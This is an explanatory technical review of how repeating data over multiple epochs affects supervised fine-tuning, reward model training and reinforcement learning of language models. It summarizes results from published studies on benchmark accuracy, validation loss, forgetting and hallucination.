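# Multiple epochs in supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning of language models

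## What it means to repeat data after pretraining

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers train it further on much smaller datasets so that it answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset, and post-training datasets are small enough that developers can train on them for several epochs. The extra epochs can help or harm the model, depending on the kind of data and the stage of training.

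Published recipes differ widely in their number of epochs. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) list two epochs over the instruction data for Olmo 3 (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), two to three for DeepSeek-R1, and fifteen for LIMO, which uses a small curated set of reasoning problems. They note that developers typically report these numbers as recipe details without testing them against alternatives.

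### The stages and their data

The usual order of stages goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes first, each example is a prompt with a demonstration answer, and the model trains to predict the answer's tokens. For reasoning models, the demonstrations include thousands of tokens of written-out reasoning before the answer. This is called long chain-of-thought (long-CoT) data.

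The next stage is preference training. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score and should score the chosen response higher. They can also train the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

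In reinforcement learning, an example is only a prompt and a way to score responses to it. The language model, called the policy, samples a response (a rollout), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score can come from a reward model, or from checking the answer against a known solution or a test suite. The second kind is called a verifiable reward.

Some recipes repeat these stages. According to Lambert's (2026) post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers can also repeat preference collection and reinforcement learning, gathering new comparisons on the latest policy each time.

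The table gives dataset sizes for InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues, and for Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, from Lambert.

| Stage | One example | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | prompt and demonstration | about 13,000 prompts | about 1 million examples |
| Preference training | prompt, two responses, label | 33,000 prompts | about 1 million pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | prompt | 31,000 prompts | about 10,000 prompts |

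Olmo 3 used 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the same recipe. Even a dataset of that size is small next to pretraining. According to figures collected in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, and all of its post-training used about 45 billion, less than one percent as many.

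Cost is one reason for the difference. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. A label from an AI model costs less than a cent, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Demonstrations rely even less on people, since stronger models now write most of them. Long-CoT data still costs money because someone has to generate the traces with a large model, filter them and validate them. In reinforcement learning, the prompts carry no human labels, and much of the expense is computing. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B used 200 GPUs for four weeks.

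Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Lambert also observes that about a million SFT prompts are enough to train an excellent model, and that returns diminish quickly beyond that.

### Loss, updates and the update budget

SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, the cross-entropy of the next token. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration answer made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

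$$\text{loss} = -\left[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\right]$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers usually leave prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. In a long-CoT example, nearly all of the terms come from the reasoning. If the reasoning trace has 5,000 tokens and the final answer has ten, the reasoning accounts for 5,000 of the 5,010 terms.

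Training takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters a little to lower it. One such adjustment is an update. The update budget is the total number of updates in a run:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{unique examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Kopiczko and colleagues used a batch size of one, so their update budget equals epochs times unique examples. Larger batches are more common. Lambert gives a post-training batch size of 256 prompts for OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model. At that size, one epoch over a million examples takes about 3,900 updates.

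Training runs with the same number of updates can process different amounts of text because examples vary in length. Across the four business datasets used in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), the number of answer tokens per example differed by a factor of about twenty. A fair comparison of small and large training sets therefore draws both from the same source. Kopiczko and colleagues did this by making each smaller set a random subset of the next larger one.

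### How researchers measure the effect

Validation loss is the average prediction error on examples held out from training, computed with the formula above. It is traditionally used to decide when to stop training. A model is overfitting when its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss rises.

Token accuracy is the share of answer tokens for which the model's most probable next token matches the data. It doesn't measure how confident the model is, so it can stay the same while the loss changes a lot. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.1 before further training and 0.001 after it, and another token is more probable both times. The token is a miss in both cases, but the loss on it rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

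Entropy measures the confidence of a prediction and can be computed without knowing the correct answer. For next-token probabilities $p_i$, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and lower entropy means higher confidence. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69; if one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Repeated training on the same texts tends to lower entropy.

For problems with a checkable answer, researchers sample several answers per problem. Accuracy is the average share of correct answers, and pass@k is the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers. Models with the same accuracy can differ in pass@k. A model that solves every problem in 4 out of 16 attempts has an accuracy of 25% and a pass@16 of 100%, while a model that solves a quarter of the problems every time and the rest never scores 25% on both. A training schedule that raises accuracy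 but lowers pass@k has made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve and made its answers less varied.

Memorization concerns single examples. In this literature it means fitting a particular training example better than the model would if the example had been left out:

$$\text{memorization}(i) = \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

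Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, estimated this quantity for preference pairs by training the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. Subtracting the result for models trained without the example matters because high token accuracy on a training example may only mean that the text is easy to predict. An example that the model would have got right without training on it has a memorization score near zero. Memorization is not necessarily harmful, and Verhoeven and colleagues cite work in which it helps a model generalize.

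Finally, results depend on what the test covers, which may resemble the training data (in-domain) or involve other subjects or skills (out-of-domain). In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe one study in which out-of-domain performance fell and then recovered during training, and another in which it rose and then fell. They suggest that the choice of test tasks may explain the disagreement.

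### Training longer, or repeating instead of adding data

"Do more epochs help?" can mean two different things.

A fixed-dataset comparison keeps the examples the same and increases the number of epochs, so the number of updates grows with the repetition. It fits the situation of a developer who cannot get more examples and wants to know when to stop training. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four and eight epochs, with a separate run and a full learning-rate schedule for each. The best number of epochs depended on the measure. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose in every setting. The score on the trained task, which an automated judge assigned, held steady or improved through eight epochs. Scores on IFEval, an out-of-domain test of general instruction-following, fell with more epochs in about half of the settings.

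A fixed-budget comparison keeps the number of updates the same, so training on more unique examples means fewer epochs. It helps determine whether more data is worth paying for when the amount of compute stays the same. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on long-CoT data for 51,200 updates, using several splits between unique examples and epochs, three of which are in the table below. The accuracy is an average over two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

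| Unique examples | Epochs | Updates | Token accuracy on training data | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 51,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 400 | 128 | 51,200 | 100.0% | 38.4% |

All three runs made the same number of updates, so the gap between the first row and the other two cannot come from longer training. The learning rate did not favor repetition either, because Kopiczko and colleagues had picked it for the single-epoch run. If the comparison instead fixed the dataset at the same 400 examples, one epoch would be 400 updates and 128 epochs would be 51,200, so any improvement could come from the repetition or from 128 times as much training.

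On ordinary business tasks, by contrast, O'Neill and colleagues got better results from different examples than from repetition. When they replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different examples, keeping the total number of example passes the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. This conflicts less than it seems to with the long-CoT experiments, where repetition also worsened validation loss but improved benchmark accuracy.

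Pretraining usually avoids heavy repetition. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) estimates that a token in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, but that the average value of repeated tokens drops to half after roughly four to ten epochs, depending on the amount of training per parameter.

### What exactly comes back

What a second epoch repeats depends on the training stage. In SFT, it normally repeats the same prompt with the same answer, token for token. The model can lower its loss by learning how to solve problems like the one in the prompt or by learning the wording of the answer.

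Training can also repeat a prompt with a new response. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) separated this from repeating whole texts. Three copies of a model each received 140 updates of 32 examples, or 4,480 example visits. The first copy trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. The second trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each. The third saw the same 579 problems in the same order and equally often, but each visit used a different correct solution, drawn from eight per problem. Because the second and third copies saw identical problems, any difference between them must come from repeating the texts.

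Reinforcement learning repeats prompts in this looser way by default. When a prompt recurs, the policy has changed and samples new rollouts, often a group for each prompt. The model trains on the same text again only if developers reuse stored rollouts for further updates. An epoch over reinforcement learning prompts is therefore much milder repetition than an epoch over demonstrations. Developers often count steps instead of epochs. In the Olmo 3 7B experiments of *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, SFT lasted two epochs, DPO one epoch and reinforcement learning 450 steps.

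Preference data adds a third element, the label. Another pass over a preference pair repeats both responses and the label, so training again pushes the scores apart in the same direction, even if the annotator chose carelessly. New responses would avoid this repetition, but each new pair would need a new label. Responses can also repeat within the first epoch. One dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues used has four responses at each of 45,800 conversation turns and yields 137,000 pairs, about three per turn. Three pairs have six places to fill, so with only four responses, at least one must appear more than once.

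## Instruction tuning for several epochs on small curated sets

Fine-tuning on general instructions for many epochs goes back at least to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for 16 epochs on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters used a batch size of 32, so 16 epochs took about 6,400 updates.

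Ouyang and colleagues' models began to overfit on validation loss after the first epoch, but they kept training because further epochs raised the reward model's scores and human preference ratings. They searched over the number of epochs and chose the final models by reward-model score on validation prompts. This score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The reward model was trained on labelers' comparisons, so the human ratings are stronger evidence that the extra epochs helped.

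The team started reinforcement learning from separate models, which it trained for only two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It picked learning rates that gave low loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text. It trained the reward model for a single epoch.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform assistant style, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They trained for 15 epochs, then chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

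They chose checkpoints by hand because perplexity, the usual measure, rose during training even as ChatGPT graded the model's answers as more helpful. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, measured here on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples. This evidence is limited because the grader was another language model and the held-out text came from a single site, which had supplied 400 of the 1,000 training examples.

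In a human comparison on 300 prompts, annotators judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. That preference can't be attributed to the number of epochs, because the two datasets also differed in quality.

Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. On this view, a small set with a consistent style could be enough, but the model still needs enough updates to learn that style. One epoch over 1,000 examples at their batch size of 32 is about 31 updates. Five to ten epochs are roughly 160 to 310 updates, which is still a short training run.

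### How answers can improve while the loss rises

Validation loss depends on how probable the model finds text that someone else wrote, whereas users read text that the model writes. A small invented example shows how validation loss can change without a matching change in the quality of the model's own text.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts ten tokens from held-out answers, assigning probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three candidates at each position. The correct token is the most likely candidate at seven positions and the least likely at the other three. Further training makes the model more confident at every position, with the same effect as cubing the three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which gives 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. It also improves the model's top choice, which is now correct at eight positions instead of seven.

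| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice correct | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss where the top choice is correct | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Loss where it is wrong | 2.30 | 5.50 |
| Average loss | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Share of the loss from wrong choices | 66% | 92% |
| Entropy at each position | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The average loss rises by 14% even though the model is right more often. The loss at each position can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so two confident mistakes outweigh the improvement at the other eight positions. If the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its average chance of drawing the correct one rises from 45% to 71%, so a reader would prefer the second model.

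In open-ended answers, many of the tokens that a model predicts poorly are not errors. If the held-out answer starts with "Yes" and the model gives "Sure" a much higher probability, the loss on that token is high, though either word would serve the reader equally well. This will happen often when a model with one consistent style is tested on text by other writers. Neither InstructGPT nor LIMA reports loss by token, so this is a possible explanation that their experiments did not test.

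Validation loss is still useful for choosing the learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size across one-epoch runs on business tasks, and found that lower validation loss went with higher judged quality. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. Loss was a poor guide to the number of epochs, since by the eighth epoch it had risen 40% to 120% above its minimum on the harder tasks without a matching fall in the judged score. However, they had produced the training examples by revising drafts until each one passed the same evaluation used to score the models, so a higher score partly means a closer fit to the criterion that shaped the examples.

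The choice also depends on how people will use the model, because overconfidence does little harm when they want one good answer and more when they want 100 different attempts. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes models for coverage, the chance that at least one of many sampled programs is correct. The epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best on pass@100, which is coverage with 100 samples. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, validation loss was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two and 0.444 after three. On MBPP+, another coding benchmark, pass@100 was 0.884 after one and two epochs and 0.872 after three. The differences are small, but their direction fits the example above. A token with probability 0.1 will almost certainly appear at least once in 100 samples, while one with probability 0.004 will appear in only about a third of such sets.

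### Epoch counts in published recipes

Later recipes range from one epoch to ten or more, and the count tends to fall as the dataset grows. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3* (2025) started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained one model to write feedback on answers and another to edit them, each for one epoch. The checkpoint with the best validation performance came about three quarters of the way through the epoch for the feedback model and was the last one for the editing model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) used ten epochs for its runs on samples of 1,000 examples.

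A recipe's epoch count is a poor guide to the length of its training run, as conversion into updates shows:

| Model | Examples | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT SFT, 1.3B and 6B | 12,725 | 16 | about 6,400 |
| LIMA, whole run | 1,000 | 15 | about 470 |
| *HelpSteer3*, feedback | about 238,000 | 1 | 1,858 |
| *HelpSteer3*, editing | about 49,000 | 1 | 385 |

LIMA's 15 epochs contain only slightly more updates than the editing model's single epoch. InstructGPT's 16 epochs contain almost 14 times as many updates as LIMA's.

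Small ablations on single tasks usually find that one epoch is too few. *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) compared one, three and five epochs on EUR-LEX, a collection of European Union legal documents to be classified by subject. The F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrong ones, was 0.624, 0.647 and 0.655 respectively. Most of the improvement came by the third epoch, and longer training lowered the score in some other cases, so the paper's experiments used three epochs.

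With still fewer examples, scores keep rising for more epochs. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* (2025) trained models on 50, 100 or 150 examples to extract biographical information about historical figures from the Chinese province of Hunan. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1 points without fine-tuning, 80.6 to 82.0 after ten epochs, and 85.4 to 85.9 after 20. After ten epochs, Qwen3-8B scored 83.5 with 50 examples and 87.6 with 100. Doubling the examples also doubled the amount of training, so the higher score could come from the longer training, the new examples, or both.

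### What the extra epochs cost elsewhere

All of these ablations test the task in the training data. The damage from extra epochs tends to appear on other tasks.

O'Neill and colleagues saw the sharpest decline after full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer-support data. Its score on IFEval, the general instruction-following test, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, lowered IFEval scores about as much as full fine-tuning did. With larger training sets of 10,000 or 15,000 examples, scores still fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.15 on average. Eight epochs of training on any one of the four business tasks also lowered the model's scores on the other three.

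Some of the harm attributed to repetition may come from making many updates at a high learning rate. In one run, O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for eight epochs instead of letting it decay. Validation loss ended almost the same, at 0.13 against 0.14, but IFEval was 0.15 instead of 0.39. This is only one run, but it shows that a model can lose much of its ability to follow instructions with little change in validation loss. Similarly, Yu and colleagues cite a study of reasoning data in which smaller learning rates gave a better balance between in-domain and out-of-domain performance.

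Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off more clearly in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. They connected Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to specialized models of DNA, RNA and proteins, then fine-tuned them on reasoning traces for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs. In the RNA task, the model was given a disease and a cell type and had to choose the most promising drug target from five candidate genes. Training and the in-domain test covered the same four diseases, while the out-of-domain test used a fifth, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma.

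For the 4-billion-parameter model, in-domain accuracy, measured on four familiar diseases, rose from about 0.78 after one epoch to about 0.91 by the sixteenth. Out-of-domain accuracy, measured on a fifth disease, peaked at around four epochs and then declined. Fesser and colleagues report a fall of roughly 18 percentage points from the peak in the RNA experiments. A developer who chose the number of epochs by in-domain accuracy alone would have trained about four times too long for the fifth disease.

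The DNA task, which is to explain how a genetic variant leads to disease through a molecular pathway, gave a similar result. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from about 0.68 to 0.90 in-domain by 16 epochs. On molecular networks absent from the training data, it peaked at about 0.73 after two to four epochs and had fallen back to about 0.68 after 32. The DNA and RNA results are averages over three random seeds.

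Adding data worked better than adding epochs. In the protein task, Fesser and colleagues held training to one epoch and increased the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000. The smaller model's score on species absent from training doubled from 0.11 to 0.22, then leveled off. The larger dataset also meant five times as many updates, so additional training does not by itself damage performance on unfamiliar cases. However, the protein runs used only one seed and did not compare more data with more epochs at an equal number of updates. Biology may also be an unusually hard test, because an unfamiliar disease can involve a different mechanism, whereas an unfamiliar mathematics problem often has the same structure as a familiar one.

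### Repeating facts the model did not know

Instruction data can also contain facts that are missing from the pretrained model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model trains on such facts repeatedly. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions, such as where a place is located, that the model had to answer without looking anything up.

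First they sorted the facts by how reliably the model could already answer questions about them. They asked each question with ten sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers. They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was correct every time, maybe known if it was correct only some of the time, weakly known if only sampled answers were ever correct, and unknown if no answer was correct.

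Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned on datasets of equal size with different mixtures of these facts. They compared stopping at the best epoch on a development set, which came after five to ten epochs, with stopping after 50 epochs, when the model answered every training question correctly. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They took falling test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination (producing false statements).

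| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Fine-tuning for fifty epochs on unknown facts made the model fail on nearly half of the questions it had answered reliably before, while the same number of epochs on well-known facts did almost no harm. The damage therefore depended on the content of the examples as well as the number of epochs.

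Timing explains why early stopping helped. The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so at the early stop it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but it prevented most of the later decline. A linear model fitted to results from all epochs and mixtures described the relationship well:

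$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \times \frac{\text{known examples fitted}}{\text{all examples}} - 8.3 \times \frac{\text{unknown examples fitted}}{\text{all examples}}$$

Suppose half of a dataset is unknown to the model. When the model has fitted 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, the formula predicts an accuracy of 39.8%. When it has fitted everything, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%. In the epochs between, the model fits mostly unknown facts, each of which lowers its expected accuracy on other questions.

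Later work supports the effect but disagrees somewhat about its timing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilt the experiment with only highly known and unknown facts, and interprets the added false answers as forgetting that occurs because training on new facts disturbs stored ones. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly lowered performance on individuals from pretraining, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. If models lose old knowledge before they learn new facts, stopping early gives less protection than it did for Gekhman and colleagues. Their model still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at the early stop, even after training on unknown facts alone.

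Learning new facts can also affect a model's output in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which names a model had learned as answers became more probable even where they were irrelevant. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found more hallucination after fine-tuning on unknown facts beyond short quiz questions, both in long-form answers and for individual claims within instruction data. An accurate, well-written curated demonstration can therefore still be a poor candidate for many epochs if it contains claims that the model could not have produced before.

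## Many epochs on a few long reasoning traces

In early 2025, two research groups each fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on about a thousand reasoning traces and greatly improved its results on competition mathematics. Both trained for several epochs, and their recipes helped make the practice common.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and solution for each. They kept 1,000 of these, selecting for difficulty, range of subjects and clean formatting. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on these for five epochs. At a batch size of 16, training took 315 updates and 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA.

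*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same model and used only 817 problems, filtered from a pool of tens of millions. The fine-tuned model reached 57.1% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning instead on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, gave a score of 6.5%, lower than before any fine-tuning. LIMO trained for 15 epochs, or about 12,000 example visits, compared with 5,000 for s1.

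Neither group isolated the effect of the number of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues mainly tested their method of selecting data. The model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 with 1,000 random examples, 50.0% with the selected 1,000, and 53.3% with all 59,000. The last two scores are hard to distinguish because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −13 to +20 percentage points). The run on all 59,000 examples used 394 GPU hours instead of seven, about 56 times as many for 59 times the examples, so it probably repeated each example about as often but made many more updates.

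Ye and colleagues varied the quality of the traces, the difficulty of the problems and the pretrained model. On one set of 500 problems, training on the best-organized solutions gave a score about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than training on the worst. The pretrained model mattered more, since the same 817 examples brought the older Qwen1.5-32B to only 10.0%. Ye and colleagues concluded that the mathematical knowledge comes from pretraining and that a few good traces show the model how to use it. This extends the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis from style to reasoning. None of their comparisons changed the number of epochs.

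The source of the traces can also have a large effect. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues regenerated the traces for the same 1,000 questions with DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the training. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

### Trading examples for epochs

The controlled evidence comes from a fixed-budget comparison that Kopiczko and colleagues published in February 2026. They trained the base versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The data came from Dolci, the SFT dataset in the Olmo 3 recipe, which contains long reasoning traces for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. They kept only the first turn of each conversation and removed incomplete traces and examples longer than 10,000 tokens. From the rest they drew nested random subsets, doubling in size from 200 to 51,200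 examples.

They trained on these subsets for 1 to 256 epochs, up to 51,200 updates at batch size one. Each combination of subset and number of epochs was a separate run from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose over the first 10% of updates and then fell along a cosine curve. Separate runs make the comparison fairer, because a checkpoint taken midway through a long run, while the learning rate is still high, would look worse than a completed run with the same number of updates. The multi-epoch runs might have scored higher still if the peak learning rate had been tuned for them instead of for the one-epoch run.

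The table shows accuracy for runs of exactly 51,200 updates, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

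All three models did far better with eight epochs over 6,400 examples than with one epoch over 51,200. Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled by 32 epochs and then stayed level. The gain appeared on every benchmark. Between one and 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B improved from 11.5% to 34.0% on GPQA, from 17.7% to 42.3% on AIME 2024, and from 22.3% to 39.2% on AIME 2025.

The Qwen models' accuracy peaked clearly, at 16 epochs for Qwen3-8B and at eight for Qwen3-4B. By 128 epochs, Qwen3-4B had lost more than half of its peak accuracy. The decline could come from too much repetition, from the narrow range of problems in a set of 400, or from both.

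### Token accuracy as a stopping rule

A developer who trains on few examples needs a way to choose the number of epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues propose adding epochs until token accuracy on the training data gets close to 100%, because their benchmark scores stopped improving at about that point. They measured token accuracy on a fixed sample of 200 training examples. This requires no held-out data or sampled answers, so it takes much less compute than running the benchmarks.

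Token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and very little on dataset size. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B predicted nearly every training token correctly whether it had trained on 200 examples or 3,200. This suggests that a developer could find a reasonable number of epochs with short runs on a small subset. Sixteen epochs over 200 examples take 3,200 updates, a sixteenth of the largest number used in these experiments.

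In these runs, stopping at a token accuracy of around 96% to 98% would have worked better than waiting for 100%. Qwen3-4B's benchmark accuracy peaked at eight epochs, when token accuracy was 96.1%. By 16 epochs, token accuracy had risen to 99.9% and benchmark accuracy had dropped by 3.4 points. From 32 epochs onward, token accuracy stayed at 100.0% while benchmark accuracy fell from 22.9% to 12.4%, so token accuracy could no longer be used to detect the decline. Qwen3-8B had its best score at a token accuracy of 97.7%, and Olmo3-7B had almost reached its plateau at 98.0%.

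Kopiczko and colleagues observe that the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, memorized its data fastest. Size may not be the only reason, because after tuning they also trained it at a learning rate 50% higher than the other two models. A different learning rate could change how many epochs a model needs to reach the same token accuracy, which is a reason to track token accuracy instead of copying an epoch count from another recipe.

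Kopiczko and colleagues call near-perfect token accuracy "full memorization", but models that had seen each example only once already got about 76% of the tokens right. The models probably did memorize most of the remaining 24%, because they got worse at predicting new examples as their accuracy on the training examples rose.

### Rising loss and lost knowledge

By the usual test of held-out loss, the best models were badly overfitted. As the number of epochs grew, Olmo3-7B's training loss approached zero and its loss on 1,000 held-out Dolci examples rose substantially. Its entropy on the same examples fell, so it was becoming more confident in predictions that often differed from the reference traces. Its benchmark accuracy still kept rising, as answer quality had for InstructGPT and LIMA. AIME and GPQA have fixed correct answers, so a grader's preferences can't explain the improvement here.

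Heavy repetition of a small dataset could still make the model forget what it knew before. To check, Kopiczko and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They compared repeated training on 200 examples with a single epoch on larger and larger datasets, matching the number of updates. Both kinds of training lowered the MMLU score, but repetition lowered it less. They conclude that repetition gives a strictly better trade-off, with higher reasoning accuracy and less forgetting.

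One test of knowledge doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Kopiczko and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the answer choices. The model didn't have to write anything, so the test can't detect whether it became worse at following instructions. O'Neill and colleagues found much of the damage from extra epochs in that ability. Even two epochs lowered IFEval scores below the 0.78 that their 8-billion-parameter model scored before tuning.

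The two experiments also have different starting points. Kopiczko and colleagues used base models, which had no instruction tuning to lose, and Dolci includes instruction-following examples. A developer who repeats a few hundred mathematics traces on a finished chat model risks losing some of its instruction tuning, and the MMLU result doesn't rule that out. MMLU scores also don't show whether a model will perform well after further fine-tuning.

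### Weak teachers and wrong answers

Dolci is a broad, carefully prepared dataset, so Kopiczko and colleagues checked whether repetition also helps with worse traces. They took problems from NuminaMath-TIR, another mathematics collection, and had two teacher models write the solutions. The teachers were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of the student, Olmo3-7B. The table gives the student's average accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

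| Epochs | Unique examples | Updates | 0.6B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 2.2% | 10.6% |
| 16 | 400 | 6,400 | 20.6% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 20.8% | 35.5% |
| 32 | 800 | 25,600 | 20.2% | 30.1% |

Repetition helped with both teachers. With the 8B teacher, training for 16 epochs on 400 examples scored almost twice as high as training for one epoch on 25,600, with a quarter of the updates.

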